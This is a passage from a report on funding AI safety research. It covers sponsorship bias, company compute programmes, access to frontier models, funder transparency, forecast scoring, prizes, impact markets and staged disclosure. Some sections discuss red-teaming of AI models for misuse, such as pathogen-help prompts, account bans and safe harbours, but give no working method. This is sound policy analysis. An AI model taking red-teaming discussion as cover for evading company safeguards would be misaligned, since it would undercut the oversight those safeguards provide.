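The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The table shows how often each outcome occurred in sponsored studies relative to the others, where 1 means no difference.

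| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95 percent interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show that the sponsor's product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 percent of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rate the quality of the evidence as moderate for results, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

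Sponsored studies did not seem to use worse methods than other studies. They did just as well on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means hiding who got which treatment. A funder therefore can't assume that a well-run experiment is free of the sponsor's influence, which may enter when someone chooses the question or decides whether to publish. If half of all studies truly favoured a product, withholding about 43 percent of the unfavourable ones would produce the ratio of 1.27.

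*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* gives two examples of how industry funders can influence which questions researchers study. Of the research projects that the food industry sponsored, 40 percent looked at lack of exercise as a cause of poor health and only 10 percent looked at highly processed food. In a 2006 overview, most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's drugs or a different dose of the same drug, rather than with a competitor's drug. An AI company could similarly pay for tests that compare its latest safeguards only with its own older ones.

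The amount of industry involvement may matter too. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92 percent of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding. This gives some support to mixing company money with other money, but companies may fully fund trials when they are most confident in the drug, which would produce the same pattern without any bias. Lundh and colleagues' review has the same problem, since nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random.

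Drug research is an imperfect comparison for AI safety research. A drug company usually wants a study to show that its drug works. An AI company may want to hear about a flaw, as long as it hears first, because it can then fix the flaw before an attacker finds it. It may even like alarming results if they concern a competitor's model or make its own products sound powerful. Companies also ran many of the sponsored drug studies themselves, which is very different from adding money to a pool that a government institute distributes.

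In other ways, the danger could be greater in AI safety. Drug trials usually have a protocol that others can compare with the published paper, while an AI researcher can change the prompts, the scoring and the model halfway through a project. A company can also change or withdraw the model, which makes it hard for others to repeat the experiment.

Studies of AI research itself provide little evidence on whether funding biases results. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. Industry funded 10 percent of the papers published between 2018 and 2022. Of these, 12 percent were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers that reported none. Company funding may have drawn attention to the topics companies favour, or companies may have funded better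 researchers. Gnewuch and Ruas did not check whether the papers' findings suited their funders, the comparison most relevant to AI safety.

### Computing credits and what researchers may publish

Adan and colleagues collected the public terms of the programmes the African projects had used. The table compares the main company programmes, as of December 2025, with the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets.

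| Programme | Length and renewal | Rules on publishing results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | One project, with no stated length; researchers must reapply | None published; usage policy applies |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | One project; researchers must reapply | None published; usage policy applies |
| Google research credits | Credits expire each cycle; competitive | None published |
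| Microsoft Azure credits | Length of the agreement; researchers must reapply | None published |
| Amazon Web Services research credits | 12 months; competitive | None published |
| Lacuna Fund | One grant cycle; competitive | Data and results must be public |

Companies without published rules may not censor anyone, since a private agreement could promise complete freedom to publish. But neither a researcher nor a foundation that pays the researcher's salary can find this out before the researcher applies. The foundation could ask to see the agreement before it pays. It should not spend $143,000 on a project if a company that contributes a few thousand dollars' worth of queries can suppress the results.

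Short programmes also make it difficult to repeat a test on each new model. IrokoBench, a test of models in African languages, combined support from five short-term sources. Using credits from several companies prevents any one company from stopping a project, but it requires several applications, and each source can run out at a different time.

NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, has promised far more computing power than any of these programmes seems to offer. In October 2026 it pledged $250 million worth over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The pledge is for computing capacity from British cloud companies, not cash, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*, and will go to leading academic laboratories, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million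 in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). It averages $50 million a year, more than the whole Alignment Project pool of about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used.

NVIDIA has less reason than OpenAI to care whether researchers find a flaw in an OpenAI model, but it has a much stronger reason to dislike research that supports limits on computing power. trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs NVIDIA, said AI's capabilities and safety must improve together. That view is reasonable, but it is also the one most favorable to NVIDIA's chip sales. Researchers who use free computing power will also still need a salary from another source.

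### When a company closes the account

Misuse research often requires prompts that AI companies forbid. To test whether a model would help someone grow a pathogen, a researcher has to ask it for help, perhaps hundreds of times, disguising the request in different ways. The company's monitoring software may be unable to distinguish these requests from an attack. If the company closes the researcher's account two months into a six-month project, the grant still has to cover about $53,000 in salary for the remaining four months at the Schmidt rate, even though the researcher can no longer test the model.

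*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of the work needed to find dangerous flaws, and let the companies close accounts without giving a reason. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its model copied existing pictures.

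Most of this evidence comes from the experiences of Longpre and colleagues and their acquaintances, and it is more than two years old. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. They also could not count researchers who never started for fear of being banned. Those who did start sometimes chose tamer attacks or told only a few friends what they had found. Some also had the impression that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to get access, which is the same kind of advantage that insiders have with funders.

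Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue them under American laws against hacking and breaking digital locks. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to penalise their accounts, with an independent review of applications and a fair appeal for anyone suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and keep dangerous details secret for an agreed time, usually 90 days.

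The most important detail of a safe harbour is who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for some security research in 2024, but reserved that decision for themselves. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal. A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal charges, so researchers who study misuse may also need assurances from governments.

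Companies could also let universities or nonprofits decide which researchers get protected accounts. Each institution would vouch for its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. This would make it harder for a company to favour researchers sympathetic to it, unless it chose only sympathetic institutions. Researchers without an institution would benefit only if some nonprofits agreed to sponsor them.

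Waiting 90 days to publish also reduces a finding's public value, by about 29 percent if that value halves every six months. The wait is probably justified for a working method of attack, because the company can use the time to fix its model. Giving the company that time is a poor reason to delay a paper that only reports how often a safeguard failed.

### Research that needs the companies' help

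OpenAI argues that some alignment research needs frontier models and more computing power than independent researchers can usually get. It does much of this work itself and says outsiders are often better placed to explore theory and unusual ideas. The projects it is helping to fund through AISI draw on fields such as game theory, cognitive science and cryptography.

Researchers can't use paid queries to study how hidden aims develop during a frontier model's training, however large their grant. Even teams that test finished models usually get limited access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The paper argues that deeper access would make tests more rigorous and trustworthy, but could strain companies' staff and carries a small risk of leaks. It therefore proposes several levels of access, matched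 to the standards in the European Union's code of practice for AI models.

Under OpenAI's division of labour, with outsiders working mainly on theory and companies running the experiments on frontier models, the companies would mostly be checking themselves. None of the African projects recorded any access to the internals of closed models or to unreleased models, so their results came too late to affect release decisions.

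Some independent experiments don't need much computing power. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group and one of the two highly rated teams in Adan and colleagues' study, used about 20 hours on high-end chips for its speech-recognition research. Researchers can test models with downloadable weights on rented machines, where nobody can close their account. This is one reason Longpre and colleagues found so much research on Meta's Llama models. The results may not hold for closed models, so it often makes sense to develop a test on an open model before using scarce access to run it on a closed one.

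### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Example | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled money with independent selection | Alignment Project | The choice of projects | Companies can stop contributing, and grantees may still need their models |
| A right to publish | Lacuna Fund's requirement for public results | The results | Researchers may still avoid awkward questions |
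| Refusing company money | Astralis | The funder's freedom to annoy companies | Grantees may still need companies' models and computing |
| Giving away shares | Coefficient Giving | The funder's decisions on policy and grants | Donors may have other investments in AI |

Pooling works best when no company provides too much of the money. If OpenAI withdrew from the Alignment Project, AISI would lose about a fifth of its pool, which would hurt the programme but not end it. A company could reduce its influence further by paying its whole contribution at the start, leaving it nothing to withhold if a paper embarrassed it. A computing pledge spread over five years therefore protects researchers' independence less than the same amount provided in advance, unless the company has no right to cancel.

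Astralis refuses money from AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. Manifund reports that it has more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates, and its expected giving for 2026 suggests that the policy hasn't left it short of money. As Manifund describes it, however, the policy doesn't exclude investors who own shares in AI companies but don't work for them. The policy would also be expensive for a smaller funder, especially now that so many potential donors work in AI.

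Coefficient Giving expects its investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, according to the Against Malaria Foundation, which gets the shares by default. Giving the shares away removes Coefficient's direct stake, but Coefficient may still benefit if they do well. It already supported the foundation, so it could give the foundation less cash and spend the difference elsewhere. It would be strange to choose a charity because Coefficient would never otherwise fund it, but giving the shares to such a charity would better separate Coefficient from their performance.

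For empirical research, a right to publish and secure access to models probably matter more than the source of funding. A researcher who tests Gemini with foundation money, using an account that Google can close, is less independent than one who takes some money from Google but has a contract guaranteeing access and the right to publish. Few individuals could negotiate such a contract, but a large funder could do it for all its grantees. AISI is especially well placed to do this because Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services already support the Alignment Project. It could ask each of them to promise all 60 grantees protected accounts, advance notice before a model changes or disappears, and the right to publish after a fixed delay.

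## Reporting, evaluation and payment for results

Researchers who win grants usually have to tell the funder what they did with the money, and they have a strong reason to do so because they may want another grant. The funder also owes some explanation to its donors, to rejected applicants and to the public. But a foundation with one or two donors can answer their questions privately, and rejected applicants can't force it to explain its decisions, so public reporting depends mostly on the foundation's goodwill.

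### What grantees report

Some funders set milestones, which are dated goals for a project. AISI, for example, pays grantees only after they report on their milestones. Milestones can reveal trouble early, but a new model may make the original plan pointless, and a researcher whose pay depends on the plan may follow it anyway. Milestones that lead to a decision are better. For example, a team might promise to find out within three months whether its jailbreak test gives the same answer on repeated runs, and to drop the test if it doesn't.

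Funders receive final reports too late to change the project, and sometimes don't receive them at all. For Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, Scott Alexander asked past grantees in many fields how their projects had gone. Six of the first 24 on the list sent no new update, though many grantees said the request had landed in their spam folders. One researcher had found the project harder than expected and returned the money. A group had published a paper on what Americans think of trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which Alexander liked, but he found it hard to tell whether it would change anyone's mind.

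A funder who counted papers would give that group one point and the honest researcher none. Counting papers would also give grantees a reason to split one result into three papers, or to make a dull result sound exciting, which another ACX grantee calls "importance hacking". That grantee, which repeats new psychology experiments, surveyed 100 academic psychologists, who rated importance hacking at least as serious a problem as p-hacking (trying different analyses until one looks significant).

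Counting papers, like counting citations, would miss much of what makes AI safety research useful. A funder could instead ask grantees to name people who used their work and say what those people did differently, then check with the people named. For FAR.AI's persuasion test, the funder would ask Google.

Reports should also record null results, and distinguish an experiment that found no effect from one that failed to test anything. If 500 conversations with a model change nobody's opinion, that is a finding. A failure such as broken scoring software is not, but is still useful for the next team to know about. One participant in a funding trial, who had received $540, admitted in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that none of the promised code, data or paper had appeared, mostly because they had personally failed to do the work. Few people would admit this on a form that also asks whether they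 want more money, but grantees will report failures more readily if the funder promises not to hold them against a later application.

A small prize might encourage researchers to admit errors in their own work. The Center for Scientific Integrity (2026) gives its Ctrl-Z Award to scientists who retract their own flawed work. One of the first winners had discovered errors in a paper while a PhD student.

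### What funders disclose

The table combines Manifund's digest with the funders' own pages and shows the position on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | What the public can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund | Proposals, grants and comments | Some regrantors' reasons |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | Reasons for all eight first-round grants | Notes on most rejected applicants |
| Long-Term Future Fund | A database of grants up to mid-2026 | Narrative reports on grants after March 2024 |
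| Transformative AI Fund | A promise of quarterly reports | All of its grants so far |
| Coefficient Giving | A database of most grants | At least $240 million in grants it announced in 2026 |
| AISTOF | Its grants through Manifund | A full list; *Trace* itemises only 9 percent of an estimated $47 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Recipients of its community grants | Its list of AI resilience grants |

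Besides the Resolution and Redwood grants, Coefficient's database omits $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The database listed about $287 million for 2026, leaving out roughly 45 percent of the known total. Coefficient had announced the missing grants itself. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, entries usually appear within a few months, and Coefficient sometimes waits for the grantee's own announcement.

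Coefficient also stopped publishing short summaries of most grants in mid-2025. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it had written that public write-ups often took weeks or months because staff had to consult the people affected, but that the benefits, including improvements in the staff's thinking, outweighed the drawbacks. That still seems right, at least for the largest grants, because a page explaining a $160 million grant would cost almost nothing compared with the grant itself.

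The OpenAI Foundation has not listed any of its AI resilience grants, although it has published details of other grants. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) names all 163 nonprofits that share a $50 million community fund, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) gives examples from more than $125 million in grants for health data. Some of the AI resilience grants may still be awaiting signatures, and some biosecurity projects may need secrecy, but neither seems likely to explain why the foundation has listed none of them.

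The Long-Term Future Fund's old reports include reasoning that a database leaves out. In EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023), a manager explained a grant to Manifold, a prediction-market company, then added two months later that they had become less sure of the grant's value, partly because money had become scarcer and $200,000 could now do more elsewhere. Donors can learn more from this than from a list of successes. EA Funds, the charity programme that runs the fund's successor, promises its first quarterly report before the end of 2026. The report will include sample explanations and will count confidential grants in the totals without naming them.

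The fullest explanations of grant decisions come from one of the smallest funders, the Corrigibility Research Fund, managed by Max Harms. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* gives the reasons for each grant, from $1,500 to $35,000, and warns that many of the recipients may not deliver much. In a companion post, *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, Harms describes rating every application and then asking Claude for a second opinion, which changed Harms's mind in about 13 percent of cases. Harms acknowledges that publishing the criteria helps applicants game them, but thought the openness was worth it. Harms had already grown suspicious of people who cited Harms's own theory without seeming to understand it.

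A funder with 232 grants a year can't write this much about each. It could explain every grant above $10 million and a random tenth of the rest. It could also publish its full list of grants as a file, as the Paul Hamlyn Foundation, a British charity, describes doing in *Transparency*, and keep a log of changes to it. Manifund noticed that the 2025 total for one of Coefficient's funds had fallen from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because Coefficient had moved or reclassified grants.

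Even a good database may be incomplete. Inside Philanthropy points out that when billionaires give through private companies or donor-advised funds (charitable accounts that another organisation administers), outsiders can't tell whether the published list includes all their donations.

### Audits and outside evaluation

An auditor with access to the funder's files could check the list and find out what the grants achieved. The auditor would read the original case for a grant, look at what the grantee produced and speak to someone who was supposed to use it. The auditor should choose the grants at random, because a funder asked for examples will offer its best ones.

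The sample can be small. If a share b of grants have a serious problem, the chance that n random audits include at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − b)^n

If 10 percent of grants had a problem, auditing 20 grants would find at least one problem about 88 percent of the time, assuming the auditor recognises it. At three days each, the 20 audits would cost about $38,000 at the Schmidt rate, less than 0.01 percent of what Coefficient gave in 2025. Any grant big enough to dominate the budget should have its own audit.

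Nobody seems to evaluate AI safety funders independently. The closest equivalent is the evaluation of groups that recommend charities and make grants by Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to donate and advises them where to give. Its *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) says that nobody independently evaluated these groups before the charity started doing so.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) recommended the Long-Term Future Fund. It found that the fund had strong applicants, a good basic process and room for more money, but recorded its reasoning poorly and answered applicants slowly. These findings mostly concern how the fund worked, not what its grants achieved. The researchers spent only about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence, so they could hardly have traced the results of many grants.

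The fund closed before Giving What We Can could evaluate it again. Giving What We Can approached eight potential evaluators working on catastrophic risks in 2026, but only Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy was available and ready (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026). Giving What We Can sensibly decided that its verdict on the Long-Term Future Fund could not apply to a new fund with a different team and scope. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when it should have made enough grants to judge. Giving What We Can will hold back at least some donations until then.

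Small donors have no current independent recommendation of an AI safety fund from Giving What We Can, the organisation best placed to give one. It may never evaluate the largest funders, because it chooses whom to evaluate partly by where its donors give. Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation could easily pay for an evaluation, provided someone else chose the evaluator and the evaluator could publish without the funders' approval.

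### Scoring a funder's forecasts

A funder can test its own judgment by writing down what it expects when it makes a grant, then checking later. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each forecast probability, p, and the outcome, y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(p − y)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose that in December 2026 a programme officer recommends $143,000 for a new test of a safeguard and makes four forecasts for December 2028.

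| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team has published the test and its results | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Another group has reproduced the main finding | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| A company confirms that it changed a safeguard because of the test | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| The lead researcher still works on AI safety | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |

The average score is 0.225, slightly better than guessing. The officer lost the most points on the best outcome, which was that a company acted on the test. The score therefore measures how well the officer predicted the results, not how valuable the grant was, and the funder needs to record both.

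Four forecasts are far too few to show whether an officer forecasts better than someone who always says 50 percent. An officer who always says 70 percent and is right 70 percent of the time will average a Brier score of 0.21 in the long run, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. It would take about 84 forecasts, or 21 grants with four each, for that gap to be twice the standard error.

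Coefficient has done this on a larger scale. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed 743 forecasts that its staff had made about grants in all its fields, and found an average score of 0.217. This breaks down roughly as

0.25 − 0.037 + 0.004 = 0.217

The 0.25 is the score for always guessing 50 percent. The 0.037 is the staff's resolution, or how well they distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The maximum possible resolution was 0.25. The 0.004 is a small penalty for imperfect calibration. In general, events the staff called 30 percent likely happened about 30 percent of the time. The staff were good at judging how uncertain they were, but not very good at predicting which events would happen. They made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, so more effort might have helped.

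Events that the funder's staff called more than 90 percent likely happened about half the time, but there were only eight such forecasts. A bigger concern is that staff usually scored their own forecasts and had not yet scored 487 of the 1,345 that were due. They could, without meaning to, put off scoring the embarrassing ones or interpret a vague one generously. Someone else should score the forecasts, and staff should word each one so that a stranger could tell whether it came true.

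*Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a similar exercise at GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. GiveWell publishes forecasts on its grant pages and has invited the public to forecast some of the same questions. Its researchers found that they and their grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. They also couldn't score some forecasts on time because GiveWell had not finished the analyses needed to score them.

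Funders should make the same forecasts about applicants they narrowly rejected, including whether each project will go ahead anyway. Comparing these applicants with the winners gives weaker evidence than a lottery would, because the funder thought the winners were better. But if the rejected applicants do just as well, either the funder can't rank proposals or its money made little difference. The Corrigibility Research Fund has named nine promising applicants it turned down. In two years, it could spend an afternoon emailing them and the eight winners to ask how their projects went.

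Evaluating rejected projects can show whether funders overlooked good work and whether that work needed their money. In a trial that Alexander ran with Manifold, nobody invested in the *Base Rate Times*, a website that presents prediction markets in the style of a newspaper. The founder built it anyway, using personal savings, and the organisers later valued it at $6,000, more than all but one of the 18 projects that found investors. The investors had overlooked a good project, but it didn't need their money to go ahead.

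### Who bears the risk when funders pay for results

With retroactive funding, the funder pays for finished work and so does not have to predict whether it will succeed. Someone else must pay for the work up front and risk losing that money if it fails. With an ordinary prize, the researcher takes this risk.

If an experiment costs $40,000 and has a one-in-four chance of earning a prize, the prize has to be $160,000 for researchers to break even on average. Four $40,000 grants would cost the same, so the prize saves money only if researchers know better than the funder which experiments will work, or if they overrate their chances and work at a loss. A researcher with $5,000 in the bank can't afford to run the experiment first, even if the odds are good. Prizes therefore favour people with a university salary, a well-paid job or a rich family.

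A contest for ideas takes less work to enter, but the total work across all entrants is still substantial. AI Alignment Awards received 118 entries and gave seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five of $1,000, so it paid at most $117,000. If each entry took a week, the entrants' work was worth about $380,000 at the Schmidt rate. Some entrants may have been writing up ideas they already had, which would make the contest a better deal for everyone.

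Harms argues in *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) that prizes reward work whose quality is visible, spare researchers an application and sometimes buy more effort per dollar than grants. Funders get that extra effort largely because researchers who don't win are unpaid. The fund handles this problem better than most. It also makes grants of around $5,000 to $35,000, so a person without savings can start on a grant and win a prize later, and good work can win more than once. Harms looks for candidates and takes suggestions by email, but gives nothing to relatives or to Harms's colleagues at the research institute MIRI. The fund paid $27,000 in prizes in July 2026 and $48,000 in September, and hopes to pay more than $60,000 in December.

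SFF is offering a much larger prize, $5 million to $20 million, for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI companies. Few people could afford to attempt this on the chance of winning. SFF says it will consider grants to help and offers to check in advance whether a plan would qualify.

### The ACX impact market

An impact market moves the risk from researchers to investors. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Update* describes the aim as making investors, instead of charitable foundations, responsible for predicting success. The trial worked as follows:

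1. The founder of a project offered shares in whatever payment it might later earn, and set a minimum price.
2. Investors bought shares, which gave the founder money to start.
3. After about six months, five judges put a value on the results.
4. The organisers bought the shares at the median of the judges' values.

Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* reports that investors spent $33,220 on 18 forecasting projects. The organisers valued the results at $21,125 to $31,125, so investors as a group lost money even at the higher figure. Only one project made a profit at first, and two more did after the organisers decided to pay extra for work they especially liked. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, gave the trial four out of ten.

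The best-funded project used $8,000 to subsidise betting on a prediction market, which the judges didn't particularly want. A commenter noted that about $7,400 of the $8,000 came from a relative of the founder. Excluding the relative's money makes the investors' choices look less misguided, but leaves only about $26,000 as a test of outside investors.

The most successful founder, Max Morawski, sold all the shares in a university teaching project for $300. The judges valued it at $7,500, all of which went to the investor, though Alexander offered to cover some of Morawski's other expenses. Researchers who badly need cash could easily make the same mistake. The organisers have considered having founders keep about a quarter of the shares, which would limit their losses.

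Six months was also too short for the judges to see many results. For one unfinished project in India, one judge proposed $50,000, while the median was $1,000. The judges had to predict how the project would turn out, which retroactive funding is meant to avoid. A longer wait would help. Having several final buyers would also help, because investors would not have to guess the tastes of one small group. The trial also admitted only accredited investors, a legal category that mostly means wealthy people, so it may have excluded many who understood the projects.

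AI safety funding would face the same problems, with larger sums and more technical work. A starting grant followed by a bonus for good results would give researchers most of the benefits through a much simpler system.

### Publishing misuse research safely

Public proposals make it easier to catch mistakes and favouritism, but a proposal for misuse research may contain instructions that an attacker could use. Manifund does no harm by publishing the titles of its misuse projects and the regrantors' reasons for funding them, but publishing a list of working prompts would be harmful.

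Harms tells applicants to treat every application as public and counts a request for privacy as a small red flag. This may be reasonable for corrigibility research, but it would be a bad rule for misuse research because it would penalise the most careful applicants. Secrecy also makes results harder to check. One ACX grantee, a biosecurity centre at Stanford, thinks its project went well but wants the details kept private, so readers have to rely on its own assessment.

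Staged disclosure avoids having to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing:

1. When it makes the grant, the funder names the recipient, the amount, the general topic and its reasons. It seals the full proposal and publishes a hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file.
2. If the researchers find a dangerous weakness, they tell the company concerned, and the government if other companies' models may share it.
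3. After a fixed delay, such as the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues suggest, they publish how often the safeguard failed, or that it held.
4. An independent reviewer decides whether the method itself can go to everyone, to vetted researchers only or to nobody, and reconsiders once the company has fixed the weakness.

The reviewer should not be the researcher, the person who proposed the grant or an employee of the company under study, which might be tempted to call an embarrassing result dangerous. The review should happen once before payment and again before publication, since experiments can produce unexpected results. The reviewer should mainly consider what the information would let a reader do that they couldn't do already. The reviewer could also ask for a safer design, such as using a harmless microbe in place of a pathogen.

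Review could prevent many of the mistakes that come from letting people fund projects alone. In the earlier example of 13 regrantors, a reviewer who catches 80 percent of harmful projects would cut the chance that any get funded from 49 percent to about 10 percent. The protection would be weaker if researchers could take refused projects to another funder with a different reviewer, so funders should share a confidential list of refusals.

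Reviewers will sometimes block good research, and secrecy could hide this. Funders could publish how many projects their reviewers refused or changed, with the reasons in general terms, and set a deadline of perhaps a week for each decision. Random audits should also cover the sealed files, with an auditor qualified to read them.
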